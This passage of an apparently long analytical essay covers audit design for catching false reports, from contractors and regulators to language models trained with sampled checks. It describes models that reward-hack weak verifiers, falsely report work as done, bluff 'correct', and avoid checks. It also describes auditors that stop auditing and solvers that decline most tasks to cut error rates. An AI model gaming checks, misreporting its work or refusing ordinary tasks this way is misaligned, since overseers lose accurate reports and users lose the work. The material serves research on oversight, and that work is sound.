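Log T checks can also be enough when a liar faces no penalty, although for a different reason. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, such as which article to recommend on a website, and learns their average payoffs from the results. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) supposes that an attacker can alter the reported payoffs but that the learner can check a limited number of them against the true ones.

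Without checks, the attacker can defeat any efficient learning method by altering about log T reports on average. The attacker reports a payoff of zero for every option except the poor one it wants the learner to choose, so the learner soon almost stops trying the others.

Rangi and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of log T checks to restore its normal performance, and that this many is enough. In their simplest method, the learner verifies every payoff while it compares the options. Once the chance of having picked the wrong one is at most 1/T, it sticks with its choice and ignores all further reports. Reaching that point takes a number of checks proportional to log T. Halving the gap between two options' average payoffs quadruples the number of checks needed to tell them apart.

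The log T result applies to the average number of checks, which can rise when two options are hard to distinguish. If the learner has K options and can make at most N checks, an attacker who can alter any number of reports can cause it a loss of at least a constant times T√(K/N). A cap that is small compared with T therefore cannot fully protect the learner.

Checks meant to learn about agents come at the start, whereas checks meant to deter lying become more frequent towards the end. A company choosing among new contractors needs both, so it should check heavily during a trial period to find out which is best, then rarely, then more often as the contract nears its end. AdaAudit follows much the same pattern, since it audits every win until it has an estimate.

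### Suppliers who report too little

If agents can only understate their results, the threat of exclusion can work without any checks. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) considers suppliers who each earn a random return when a principal selects them. The supplier hands over the amount it reports and keeps the rest. It can't report more than it earned, just as an online shop can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one.

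The principal first tries the suppliers in turn and drops any whose average reported return is clearly below the best. A supplier who keeps more for itself risks being dropped sooner. Once only one supplier is left, it gets all the remaining rounds as long as it keeps handing over about as much as the runner-up did. At the end, the principal pays the winner a bonus of roughly the difference between its reports and what the runner-up would have handed over, and pays the others smaller bonuses that increase with their reported returns.

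Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that each supplier then does best by reporting everything, whatever the others do. The principal gets about as much as the second-best supplier would produce, minus a loss from learning. That loss grows in proportion to log T divided by the gaps between suppliers, or to √(KT log T) in the worst case. If three suppliers average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 over 10,000 rounds, the best one hands over nearly 8,000 and gets about 2,000 back, which leaves the principal with nearly 6,000. No scheme without checks can guarantee more in general, because the best supplier can win the work by offering only slightly more than the second-best can.

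An earlier scheme by Braverman and colleagues gave every supplier a trial of fixed length. Suppliers could keep money throughout the trial without shortening it, so longer trials required larger bonuses to make suppliers honest. For the same reason, a company trying out contractors should be able to end a trial early.

This method doesn't help with a contractor who falsely reports repairs as done, because it relies on agents being unable to overstate. But a payment at the end can also solve the last-round problem in the repair contract. The company could hold back $100 of the contractor's early pay and return it after the last report, unless it has found a lie. The required check rate would then be 50/(100 + 10R), which is 50% for the last report and lower for all the others. The company would need about 23 checks instead of 32, and could deter lying even in the last report.

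### Inspecting a condition that lasts

Each repair report concerns a separate fact, so the contractor must not be able to predict which reports the company will check. If the reports concern a lasting condition, such as whether a factory meets a safety standard, scheduled inspections can work, because a lapse today may still be visible at the next visit. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a firm whose compliance changes at random times. Effort makes compliance more likely but can't guarantee it, and the regulator can't see either one without an inspection.

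In the regulator's best equilibrium, the firm always makes its full effort and admits every lapse immediately. While the firm reports compliance, it pays nothing, and the regulator inspects it at fixed intervals. When the firm admits a lapse, it pays a one-off fine and then a continuing fine, and the regulator suspends inspections until the firm reports that it is compliant again. If an inspection exposes a false report, the firm pays the maximum penalty.

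The one-off fine for admitting a lapse starts near zero after each inspection and rises as the next inspection approaches. If admitting early didn't reduce the fine, a firm might hide a lapse and hope to recover before the inspectors arrived. The US Environmental Protection Agency's self-policing programme also reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

For example, suppose that full effort costs a firm $1 million a year and that its compliance is redetermined about once a year, with a 90% chance of a good result if it makes the effort. The maximum penalty is $50 million, and both sides discount the future at 5% a year. By Wagner and Knoepfle's formulas, the regulator inspects every 2.7 years. The running fine is about $1.6 million a year, and the one-off fine depends on when the firm admits the lapse:

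| Time since the last inspection | One-off fine for admitting a lapse |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.14 million |
| 1 year | $2.5 million |
| Just before the next inspection | $17 million |

Doubling the maximum penalty to $100 million lengthens the interval only to 3.7 years. The interval also depends on how often compliance can change. In the original example, it is about 5.8 years if compliance can change once a decade. It is under 9 months if compliance can change five times a year, because a hidden lapse may then correct itself before the inspection. It is also shorter, about 3.5 years, if compliance can change only once every 17 years, because effort then makes a difference so rarely that the regulator must provide a stronger incentive to sustain it.

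Random inspections would cost less if the regulator could commit to them. Wagner and Knoepfle use a fixed schedule because their regulator cannot commit to random ones, and a firm notices at once if a scheduled inspection doesn't take place.

### Agents with no stake in the future

Exclusion deters an agent only to the extent that it values the work it would lose. The schemes above that rely on exclusion all assume that the same agent stays in the relationship and cares about later rounds. An AI system may meet neither condition.

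Suppose the contractor is an AI model that its developer will replace after 20 more repairs. Even if the company needs 1,000 more repairs, the model will do only 20 of them, so the company has to check 25% of the model's reports rather than 0.5%. Checking 0.5% may still be enough if the model cares about what happens to its successor, or if the developer controls how the model reports and wants to keep the contract. The company needs some reason to believe this before it relies on the lower rate.

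Copying causes a different problem, because if an excluded model can return under a new name, it loses only the cost of getting back in. If a new account costs $100 and a lie gains $50, the company has to check half the reports throughout the contract, however long it is. The company would do better to exclude the developer or operator along with all of its copies. Whoever owns the copies would then lose more, but this does not deter an individual copy that places no value on the other copies' work.

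The hardest case is a model that puts no value on later tasks. If its training rewarded it separately for each task, it may never have had a reason to give up a gain now for more work later. For such a model, v in the formula is zero, and no check rate is high enough. Holding back $100 doesn't help either if the model has no use for money.

The company then has to treat every report as if it were the last and make the penalty part of the reward for the current task. If it can't do that, it can impose the loss on a person or firm that values future business and can change how the model behaves. A developer that could lose a large contract over one false report has a reason to train its model not to make one, even if the prospect of losing the contract has no effect on the model's behavior.

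## Making sure the checks are carried out

The check rates in the earlier sections assume that the company makes the checks it has announced. But once the contractor has submitted all 1,000 reports, spending twenty hours of engineering time on the 20 promised checks can't change what the contractor wrote. A company that is free to skip the checks will therefore skip them, and a contractor who foresees this has no reason to be honest.

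The company would therefore do better if it could bind itself in advance to checks that it will later want to skip. Economists call this *commitment*. Even without it, a company that expects to work with the same contractor for years has some reason to carry out the checks it promised, but only if the contractor can tell whether it did.

### The inspection game

Without commitment, the two sides are playing what economists call an *inspection game*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither side can settle on one course of action. If the contractor always lies, the company wants to check everything. The contractor then tells the truth, so the company stops checking and the contractor goes back to lying. In the only equilibrium, the contractor sometimes lies and the company sometimes checks.

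Agarwal and colleagues apply the game to two language models, a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to audit each answer. They use these quantities:

- Ω is the temptation, or what the solver gets from a false answer whether or not the auditor catches it.
- r_A − r_M is the penalty difference, or how much less the solver gets if an audit finds its answer false.
- r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a false answer.
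- r_audit is the cost of any audit.
- r_fp is the extra cost of auditing an honest answer, which the basic model always counts as a false alarm.

A false answer brings the solver Ω and costs it r_A − r_M if there is an audit. Lying and honesty are therefore equally good when the probability of an audit is

p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

This is the earlier threshold, G/(G + L), because the penalty difference has to cancel the gain as well as impose the loss.

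An audit earns the auditor r_catch if the answer is false and costs it r_fp if the answer is honest, and it costs r_audit either way. Auditing and not auditing are equally good for the auditor when the share of honest answers is

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

In equilibrium both conditions hold, since otherwise one side would always do the same thing and the other would take advantage of it.

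If the temptation is 0.2 and the penalty difference is 1, the auditor audits 20% of answers. If the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses another 0.5 for a false alarm, the solver is honest 0.9/1.5, or 60%, of the time. So 32% of all answers are false and are not audited.

### Why heavier penalties do not buy more honesty

If the penalty difference doubles to 2, the audit rate falls to 10%, but the solver is still honest only 60% of the time. The heavier penalty at first gives the solver a reason to lie less. With fewer lies to catch, auditing is no longer worthwhile, so the auditor audits less until lying is as attractive as before. Because the solver lies just as often and fewer answers are audited, the share of answers that are false and escape an audit rises from 32% to 36%.

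This is the *paradox of penalties*, which Tsebelis (1990) derived in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* from a game between criminals and the police. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the gain from crime doesn't affect the equilibrium crime rate either. For an agent's reports, this means that a larger gain from lying leads to more checks but leaves the rate of lying unchanged.

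Honesty depends only on the auditor's own rewards and costs:

| Change to the auditor's rewards | Honest answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| An audit costs nothing | 67% |
| A catch earns 2 instead of 1 | 76% |
| A false alarm costs nothing | 90% |
| A catch earns 59.5 | 99% |

Reducing the cost of false alarms helps most here, while removing the last few lies by rewarding the auditor for catches is very expensive. No finite reward removes every lie, because an auditor would have nothing to catch if the solver were perfectly honest. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) found that paying more for catches can backfire in some versions of the game.

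People do not follow the theory exactly. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. A heavier penalty may therefore make people somewhat more honest even without commitment.

The paradox disappears if the principal can commit to an audit rate. In the example, if it binds itself to audit 21% of answers, a lie loses the solver 0.01 on average, so every answer is honest. Without commitment, it audits 20%, and two in five answers are false. A principal that can keep its promise therefore gets full honesty by auditing one more answer per hundred. As Becker's argument implies, it can then double the penalty and halve the audits, and every answer will still be honest.

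In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues have the principal commit to an audit rule first. Their example is a hospital that audits employees' access to health records, and they want the rule to work even when employees know it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that an inspector with a limited number of visits does better by committing.

### Training the solver and auditor together

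Agarwal and colleagues try to keep the auditor active by changing the rewards during training. They train two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver writes a program for each task or declines. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that should expose a bug or lets the program pass. Each of the 80 rounds has four steps:

1. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards. One set pays the solver more for declining, for example, and another penalises missed bugs more heavily.
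2. The solver trains for 75 steps under those rewards, and then the auditor does the same.
3. The researchers score the pair on other tasks. A correct program that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a caught bug 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught bug −1.
4. The controller updates its estimate of how well that set of rewards works. It then tends to pick sets that have scored well or that it has tried less often.

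They compare this with training the solver alone and with two versions that train both models under fixed rewards. A "hallucination" here is a wrong program that the solver submits instead of declining:

| Training method | Hallucinations, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
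| Both models, default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% lower than the best of the other methods. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% under right-or-wrong rewards.

Under the default rewards, the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time when it was evaluated partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so auditing was no longer worthwhile. This can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's output on the held-out tasks was still wrong at the end of training. The default rewards also penalized the auditor by 2 for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but didn't penalize it for declining to test a faulty program. A small model that often writes bad tests might therefore earn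 the most reward by declining, however many bugs there are.

Much of the improvement under changing rewards came from the solver declining more often. It tended to decline tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 86% of the tasks it had declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and its overall score was lower than the untrained model's. A solver can also easily get a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. In another run, a solver trained alone with a small reward for declining got its rate down to 1% by declining 97.5% of tasks.

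The main comparison also used only one training run per method, and the controller's choices may have mattered little. The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and by the end its ratings of them were almost equal. The benefit could have come from variety alone, or from the sets that gave higher rewards for declining. Comparing the controller with a fixed rotation through the same eight sets would help show whether its choices mattered.

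A developer who trains a single model on checked outputs can write the check rate into the training code, so the checks don't depend on the auditor's incentives. A company with human engineers has to commit itself to checking in other ways.

### A published draw

The company can use a public lottery to choose which reports to check. Before the work starts, it publishes a formula that turns the winning numbers of a particular draw into 20 report numbers. The draw is held after the last report is due, so the contractor can't tell in advance which reports will be checked. The company can't replace an awkward check with an easy one, and after the draw anyone can work out which 20 reports it was supposed to check.

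The company then publishes the result of every check, including those that find no problems. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the regulator inspects on a fixed schedule because the firm would notice a missed visit. Publishing which reports were randomly selected makes a missed check just as easy to notice.

Randomly selecting a report does not ensure that anyone checks the code, so the contract also needs a penalty for skipping checks. If a check takes an hour of engineering time that costs $60, the company could promise to pay the contractor $100 each time it fails to publish the result with the engineer's test log. Skipping a check would then save the company $60 but lose it $100, for a net loss of $40. To be believed, the company gives up the freedom to use those hours elsewhere, even when it is sure the reports are true.

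### A protected budget

The company can also make a nonrefundable advance payment for the twenty hours, for example to an outside testing firm, so that skipping the checks saves no money.

A protected budget also guards against doubts about whether the principal can check. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies a firm that does not know whether its inspector is working normally or has too few resources. Each period without an audit makes a shortage seem more likely to the firm. After enough of these periods, the firm breaks the rules even if the inspector is trying as hard as it can.

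Suppose a normal inspector audits 30% of the time and an under-resourced one 5%, and the firm initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its inspector is under-resourced. It then expects an audit 27.5% of the time. After six periods without one, it expects an audit just under 20% of the time. If the firm reports truthfully only when it expects an audit at least 20% of the time, and it considers only the current period, it will now start to cheat. A normal inspector has a 12% chance of going six periods without an audit.

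The remedy is to guarantee a minimum audit rate. If even an under-resourced inspector could audit 20% of the time, the firm's estimate could never fall below that. With the same initial average, the normal rate would drop only from 30% to 28.3%. Lukyanov finds that raising the minimum keeps expected auditing higher through a run of missed audits. However, he does not predict how soon a firm would start to cheat, and a firm that values the future might take a very long time.

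The IRS, the US tax agency, is an example of how an announced rate can lapse. In February 2020, the Treasury Secretary ordered it to audit at least 8% of high-income returns each year. According to TIGTA (2024), the Treasury's inspector general for tax, the IRS agreed to apply this to incomes of $10 million or more, but warned of significant opportunity costs. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the IRS met the target for 2018, 2019 and 2020, but that a preliminary figure for 2021 was below 3%.

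Michael Cohn writes in Accounting Today's *IRS lowered its sights on high income taxpayer audits* that by February 2023 IRS executives considered the order obsolete, and that the agency later stopped producing the report that tracked the rate. He writes that officials had found the audits unproductive because so many led to no change in the tax. They shifted their attention to incomes of $400,000 or more.

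Successful deterrence would produce many clean audits, but so would poor selection or careless auditing. An agency that judges audits by what they find will tend to cut them in all three cases. The new priority was also at risk. Accounting Today's *IRS high-income taxpayer audits in doubt after layoffs* reports that the number of revenue agents, who carry out the more complex audits, later fell by about 31%.

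### Testing the checker with planted errors

An engineer who does the checks for the company is also tempted to skip them. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can report whichever result earns the bonus without counting.

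In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob then has to count the till to know which report will get him paid.

The company can do the same by planting false reports of its own in the engineer's queue. Suppose 5% of the queue is planted, and the engineer values the hour of effort each check takes at $60. In Rahman's scheme, the company pays about $63 for passing a genuine report and $1,200 for catching a planted one. Giving either answer without checking earns $60 on average. Checking earns $120, which leaves $60 after subtracting the effort, so slightly higher payments make checking worthwhile. If 20% of the queue is planted, the payments are a more manageable $75 and $300, but one check in five goes to a report that the company already knows is false.

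Under this deal, an engineer who finds a lie loses the payment for passing that report. The company should therefore also pay for findings that a second engineer confirms.

Planting errors is a common way to test checkers. In Rahman's examples, airport screening software adds images of bombs to X-rays of luggage, and an online marketplace mixes images of known quality into its workers' tasks. The method fails if the contractor can tell the engineer which reports are planted, or if the engineer can recognise them. An AI checker might learn to be careful only with errors that look planted, so the company should copy the planted errors from actual false reports.

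*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that some such device is necessary in blockchains, which are shared digital records whose users verify one another's entries. If a verdict is pass or fail, honest work always passes and checking costs something, no payment rule has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checker are both always honest, because when all the work is honest, a checker can pass everything without looking and never be wrong. Planted errors give the checker something to find even when all the work is honest. Where nobody can be trusted to know the right answers, the paper combines planted errors with peer prediction, but its guarantee for each checker assumes that the other checkers are honest.

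### Paying checkers when they find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators that inspect AI companies. A *bounty* pays only for catching unsafe behaviour. *Vigilant* pay goes to every regulator except those that missed something they should have found. In the paper's model, AI companies see how good a regulator is before deciding how safe to be.

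Suppose good inspection costs a regulator 1, the government pays 2, and only good inspection deters unsafe behaviour. With a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour, a good regulator deters everyone, catches nobody and loses 1. A poor regulator also catches nobody but loses nothing, so regulators choose to inspect poorly. With vigilant pay, a good regulator earns 2 and keeps 1 after costs. A poor one misses unsafe behaviour and earns nothing if the government finds out, so the government still needs some ability to check for itself. Bova and colleagues also warn that overly generous payments can lead to too much regulation where the risks are low.

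A company can pay its engineer a flat fee for each check and deduct money for each false report the engineer passes. It could find missed lies by having someone else recheck a few of the reports the engineer passed. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI auditors, in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. But if nearly all the reports are true, rechecking them will almost never expose an engineer who didn't look. The company can expose such an engineer by planting reports it knows are false. If one report in ten is planted and the engineer loses at least $600 for passing it, an hour spent checking a report saves the engineer at least $60 on average.

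A checker may also have a reason to favor the party being checked. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2022), in *Monitoring with career concerns*, find in their model that long-serving monitors accept bribes to hide evidence, and that term limits reduce the agent's incentive to shirk. The company should therefore rotate the engineers who do the checks, although each new one will need time to learn the code. It should also choose and pay them itself. A reform of pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly took those decisions away from the factories being audited.

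## Using sampled checks to train a language model

Suppose the contractor is an AI coding agent that the company's developers can train. In the schemes so far, the company offers the agent a deal and relies on it to recognize that lying would leave it worse off. Training doesn't require a deal. The developers have the model write many reports, score some or all of them, and adjust the model's weights to make the kinds of report that scored well more probable.

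Describing a reward in a prompt often has little effect, as the earlier tests with stated audit rules suggested. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that incentive wording in prompts had no detectable effect on how often agents completed their tasks, though it did not measure honesty.

### From a check to a change in the model

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, often 8 or 16, and each answer gets a reward. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average.

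Suppose the agent has not finished a repair. The developer's program gives a reward of 0.5 for reporting "not done", 1 for "done", and −1 for a "done" that a check proves false. If the program checks 20% of "done" reports, a false one gets an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest report. Training therefore makes lying more common, even though the program penalises one lie in five. If the program checks 30%, a false "done" gets 0.4 on average, and training makes lying rarer. The average rewards for lying and honesty are equal at a check rate of 25%, which is the earlier threshold, G/(G + L), with a gain G of 0.5 and a loss L of 1.5.

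The strength of the effect depends on how often the model lies already. If it reports honestly with probability h, an honest report beats the group's average by 1 − h times the difference between the two average rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that the total push towards honesty is proportional to

h × (1 − h) × (average reward for honesty − average reward for lying).

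The difference in reward between lying and reporting honestly determines which of the two training pushes the model toward. The push is strongest when the model lies half the time, about 25 times weaker when it lies 1% of the time, and zero when it always or never lies. Training can therefore penalise only the lies, and reward only the honest reports, that the model produces during training.

Rare lies are nearly as hard to penalise. Suppose the developer trains the agent on 100,000 repairs and checks a random 2% of its reports. If 5% of the reports are false, the developer penalises about 100 lies. If one in 10,000 is false, there are only about ten lies, and there is an 82% chance that the checks miss them all. Whether the agent stops telling such lies then depends on how much penalising other lies also discourages these.

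### Counterfactual oversight

The developer can check a random 2% of reports and train the model only on those. Among the checked reports, a false "done" scores −1 and an honest report scores 0.5, so training favors honesty at any check rate. Few contractors would accept being paid for only one report in fifty, but an unchecked report leaves the model's weights unchanged, so checking fewer reports slows training without changing its direction.

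The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who called it *counterfactual oversight*. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, described it more plainly as labelling a random subset of the system's outputs and training on that subset continuously. The oversight is counterfactual because training favours outputs that the overseer would have approved of if asked, even though nobody asks about most of them. Training has to continue while the system is in use because new tasks arrive and because the model, as it changes, may produce kinds of false reports that earlier labels didn't cover.

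All this assumes that the model can't tell which outputs will be checked. The developer should draw the sample after the model has finished writing, using random numbers that never appear in its input. The checked tasks also have to look like the rest. If engineers check only the repairs that come with a test suite, training may produce a model that is honest about those repairs but not about others, and its dishonesty about the others would not lower its reward.

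The drawback of checking only 2% of reports is that the model learns nothing from the other 98%, even about how to do the repairs. Developers therefore usually use a quick automatic check, such as a few software tests, to reward every output. They can then add a slower but reliable check of some outputs.

### Adding audits to a cheap check

A submitted program is in effect a report that the task is done. If it passes the cheap check without doing the task, it is a false report that earns full reward. (Researchers call this a *reward hack*, and here it is simply a cheat.)

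Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that training can teach a model to pass an incomplete check without doing the task correctly. They had a small language model replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that passed the check. After 20 rounds of training, 99.4% of the answers to test questions passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

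Analyzing the training record can't, in general, show whether the answers that pass the routine check are correct. Suppose that every passing answer is correct in one case and that some are wrong in another. The routine check gives the same marks in both cases, so the training runs and their records are also the same. An alarm based on the record would sound equally often in both. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce cheating without also reducing correct answers. The developer needs some information about correctness from outside the routine check.

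Moya and colleagues audited each passing answer with a fixed probability and trained against the cheats they found. They also removed any part of this correction that would have changed the overall pass rate. If every correct answer passes, a correction that makes cheats rarer and leaves the pass rate unchanged must make correct answers more common. Correctness on the test questions was 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

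The formal guarantee assumes that the audits cover every cheat the model produces. A quarter was probably enough here because the cheats were so alike that training against one also made the others less likely. A model with many unrelated ways of cheating might need far more audits.

### Which answers to audit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ask how to spend a limited number of audits, and what reward to give a cheat that an audit catches. They trained models in two settings:

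| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Programming problems | Reach a target number by arithmetic |
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Answers per training step | 16 problems, 16 answers each | 32 problems, 8 answers each |
| Cheap check | Runs the tests, or a test function in the answer itself | Runs a test on the model's solution file |
| Strong check | Runs the real tests | Compares the solution with the original numbers and target |
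| Reward for passing, failing, malformed | 3.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.2, 0.2, 0 |
| Share of passing answers audited | 33% | 28% |

All runs lasted 40 steps and started from models that already cheated in about a quarter of their answers. In the main comparison, a caught cheat in LeetCode scored −2.5, as far below the failing mark as a pass is above it.

The simple formula predicts that random audits will fail here. An undetected cheat scores 3 points more than an honest failure and a caught one scores 3 points less, so audits must cover at least half of the passing answers to deter cheating. With a third audited, a cheat still averages 1.5 points, while an honest failure gets 0.5.

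Li and colleagues' method audits whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest answers passed. Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 passing answers and the budget is 8 audits. The method audits all the passing answers in the first three groups, which uses 6 audits. It then audits the group of 6 with probability 2/6, so that it averages 8 audits in total.

This order arises because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If one answer in 16 passes, it scores 2.8 points above the group's average. If 12 pass, each scores only 0.75 points above it, and if all 16 pass, none is above average and the group has no effect on training. A cheat therefore influences the model most when few other answers pass, so an audit that reverses this influence has the most effect in those groups.

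The shares of cheats in the last ten steps on LeetCode, over three runs of each audited method, were:

| Answers audited | Cheats |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Single passing answers at random | 45.6–55.8% |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

The last method removed cheating within about ten steps. It also used about half as many audits as the random methods, because the number of audits is set as a share of passing answers, and fewer answers passed once cheating stopped. On problems not used in training, the model cheated in at most 0.3% of answers, compared with 49–62% after random group audits, but it did not solve detectably more problems. In Countdown-Code, one run with random group audits ended with 50.1% cheats, compared with 0.1% for the last method, which also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems.

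### What a caught cheat should score

If a caught cheat gets the same score as a failed answer, which is the natural choice, an audit can stop cheating from being reinforced without making it any less likely. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, four cheat and twelve fail. If the audit lowers each cheat's score from 3.5 to 0.5, the score for failing, all 16 answers have the same score and the model learns nothing from the group.

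If a caught cheat scores −2.5 instead, the group's average falls to −0.25. Each cheat is now 2.25 below average and each honest failure is 0.75 above it. Without an audit, the cheats would have been 2.25 above average and the failures 0.75 below, so the penalty exactly reverses what the model would have learned.

The choice of penalty made a large difference in LeetCode. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and gave caught cheats the failing mark, 46% of answers late in training were cheats. Using the reversing penalty instead cut this to 0.04%. Even auditing every passing answer didn't work reliably with the failing mark. In three runs, 21%, 1% and 8% of answers were still cheats.

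Becker's trade-off works only up to a point here. Many versions of GRPO, including the one used for LeetCode, divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A very large penalty also increases the standard deviation, which largely cancels the penalty's effect. With 16 answers in a group, no advantage can fall below −3.75, however severe the penalty. In a group where every passing answer is a cheat, any penalty that lowers a cheat's reward below a failing answer's has almost the same effect.

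The experiments with smaller budgets show this limit. Auditing 20% of passing answers, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, suppressed cheating in both runs, but auditing 10% left it above 40%. Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 at the 10% budget cut cheating to about 2%, but it rose to 45% as training continued. Scaling up the audited groups' advantages after the division worked better. In a single run with a 10% budget, a factor of 3.1 reduced cheating to 0.04%.

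### Noise and blind spots

In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues also tried two versions of the rescaling described earlier, which divides the effect of each check by its probability. Both reduced cheating to about 2% or less, but the share of new problems the models solved was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the fewest-passes-first method.

Auditing everything did not cause this loss. It stayed within about two points of the fewest-passes-first method, which used only 28% as many audits. The loss must therefore come from the randomness of the corrections, since their average effect is the same as a full audit's. In theory, a rare, heavily weighted check does no harm to an agent that responds only to averages, but it can disrupt the training of a real model.

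The order of audits also matters, because auditing the groups with the fewest passes first can miss widespread cheating. In the runs that gave caught cheats only the failing mark, cheating spread, and the share of cheats in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. The groups with the fewest passes then contained no more cheats than randomly chosen groups. If all 16 answers cheat in the same way, the method audits them last, and nothing in that group's rewards discourages the cheating. A developer should add a minimum level of random audits across all groups, although Li and colleagues did not test this combination.

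The results come from two settings and models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and 40 training steps are too few to show whether cheating would return. The strong checks were easy to run and assumed to be reliable. If a strong check has faults, the same training would push the model towards exploiting them.

### Checking one claim or all four

A single report often contains several claims, and checking one of them at random costs less than checking them all. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* tried this with its trader and risk manager. The trader attached up to four checkable claims to each proposal, including its intent and whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager again audited 30% of proposals:

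| Claims checked per audit | Audits that failed | Accepted proposals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% |

The paper concludes that the threat of a small random check is enough to keep the whole report truthful. The first column of results makes this doubtful. If 26% of full audits find a faulty claim, checking one claim in four at random should find a fault at least 6.5% of the time, unless the trader behaves differently. The random checks never found a fault. Some of the audit's tests compare claims with one another, so checking a single claim may not have been able to expose the usual fault.

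The trader also never learned from being caught, because nobody trained it on the results. Something other than the audits may have kept bad proposals out, so the experiment can't show how many claims need checking.

In training, a developer can calculate how much larger the loss for a discovered false claim must be when it checks fewer claims. If it checks 30% of reports and all four claims in each, it has a 30% chance of discovering any given false claim, and the loss has to be at least 2.3 times the gain. If it checks only one claim in each of those reports, the chance falls to 7.5% and the loss has to be at least 12.3 times the gain. For the same number of checks, checking one claim in each of four reports is usually better than checking four claims in one report, because false claims are likely to occur in the same report.

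### When only one of the answers can be confirmed

Tests can confirm some reports but not others. If the agent says that a program is faulty and gives an input on which it fails, one test shows whether the report is true. If the agent says that the program is correct, tests can disprove the report but can't confirm it.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when training pays for both. In their code experiments, a model reads a program and earns b for answering "correct", without any check. It earns r for answering "buggy" if the failing input that it supplies really does make the program fail. On a faulty program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. The honest answer pays r only with the probability, p, that the model finds a valid input. The bluff therefore wins on average unless

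p × r > b.

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's coding models found valid inputs 73.5% of the time before this training, so the reward for a confirmed fault had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". They tested the threshold in seven settings, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, and honesty did not collapse in any run above it.

Below the threshold, honesty usually collapsed, but some runs just below it recovered. Practice made the models better at finding proof, which raised p during training. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was therefore the same at first, but getting better at finding proof no longer increased it. In one logic setting slightly below the threshold, all four runs with the checker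 ended 68–85% honest, while honesty collapsed in all four runs with the lottery.

Too high a reward for confirmed faults can make a model less likely to call correct work correct. When the average reward for the honest answer was three times that for the bluff, two coding models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. Starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model had improved worked better than using the lower reward throughout. On harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the lower reward, while the same model trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

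A model that has stopped reporting honestly may still contain the right answer. In the simpler logic puzzles, a basic classifier could identify the true answer from the model's internal activity. Training had changed what the model reported but not its ability to distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

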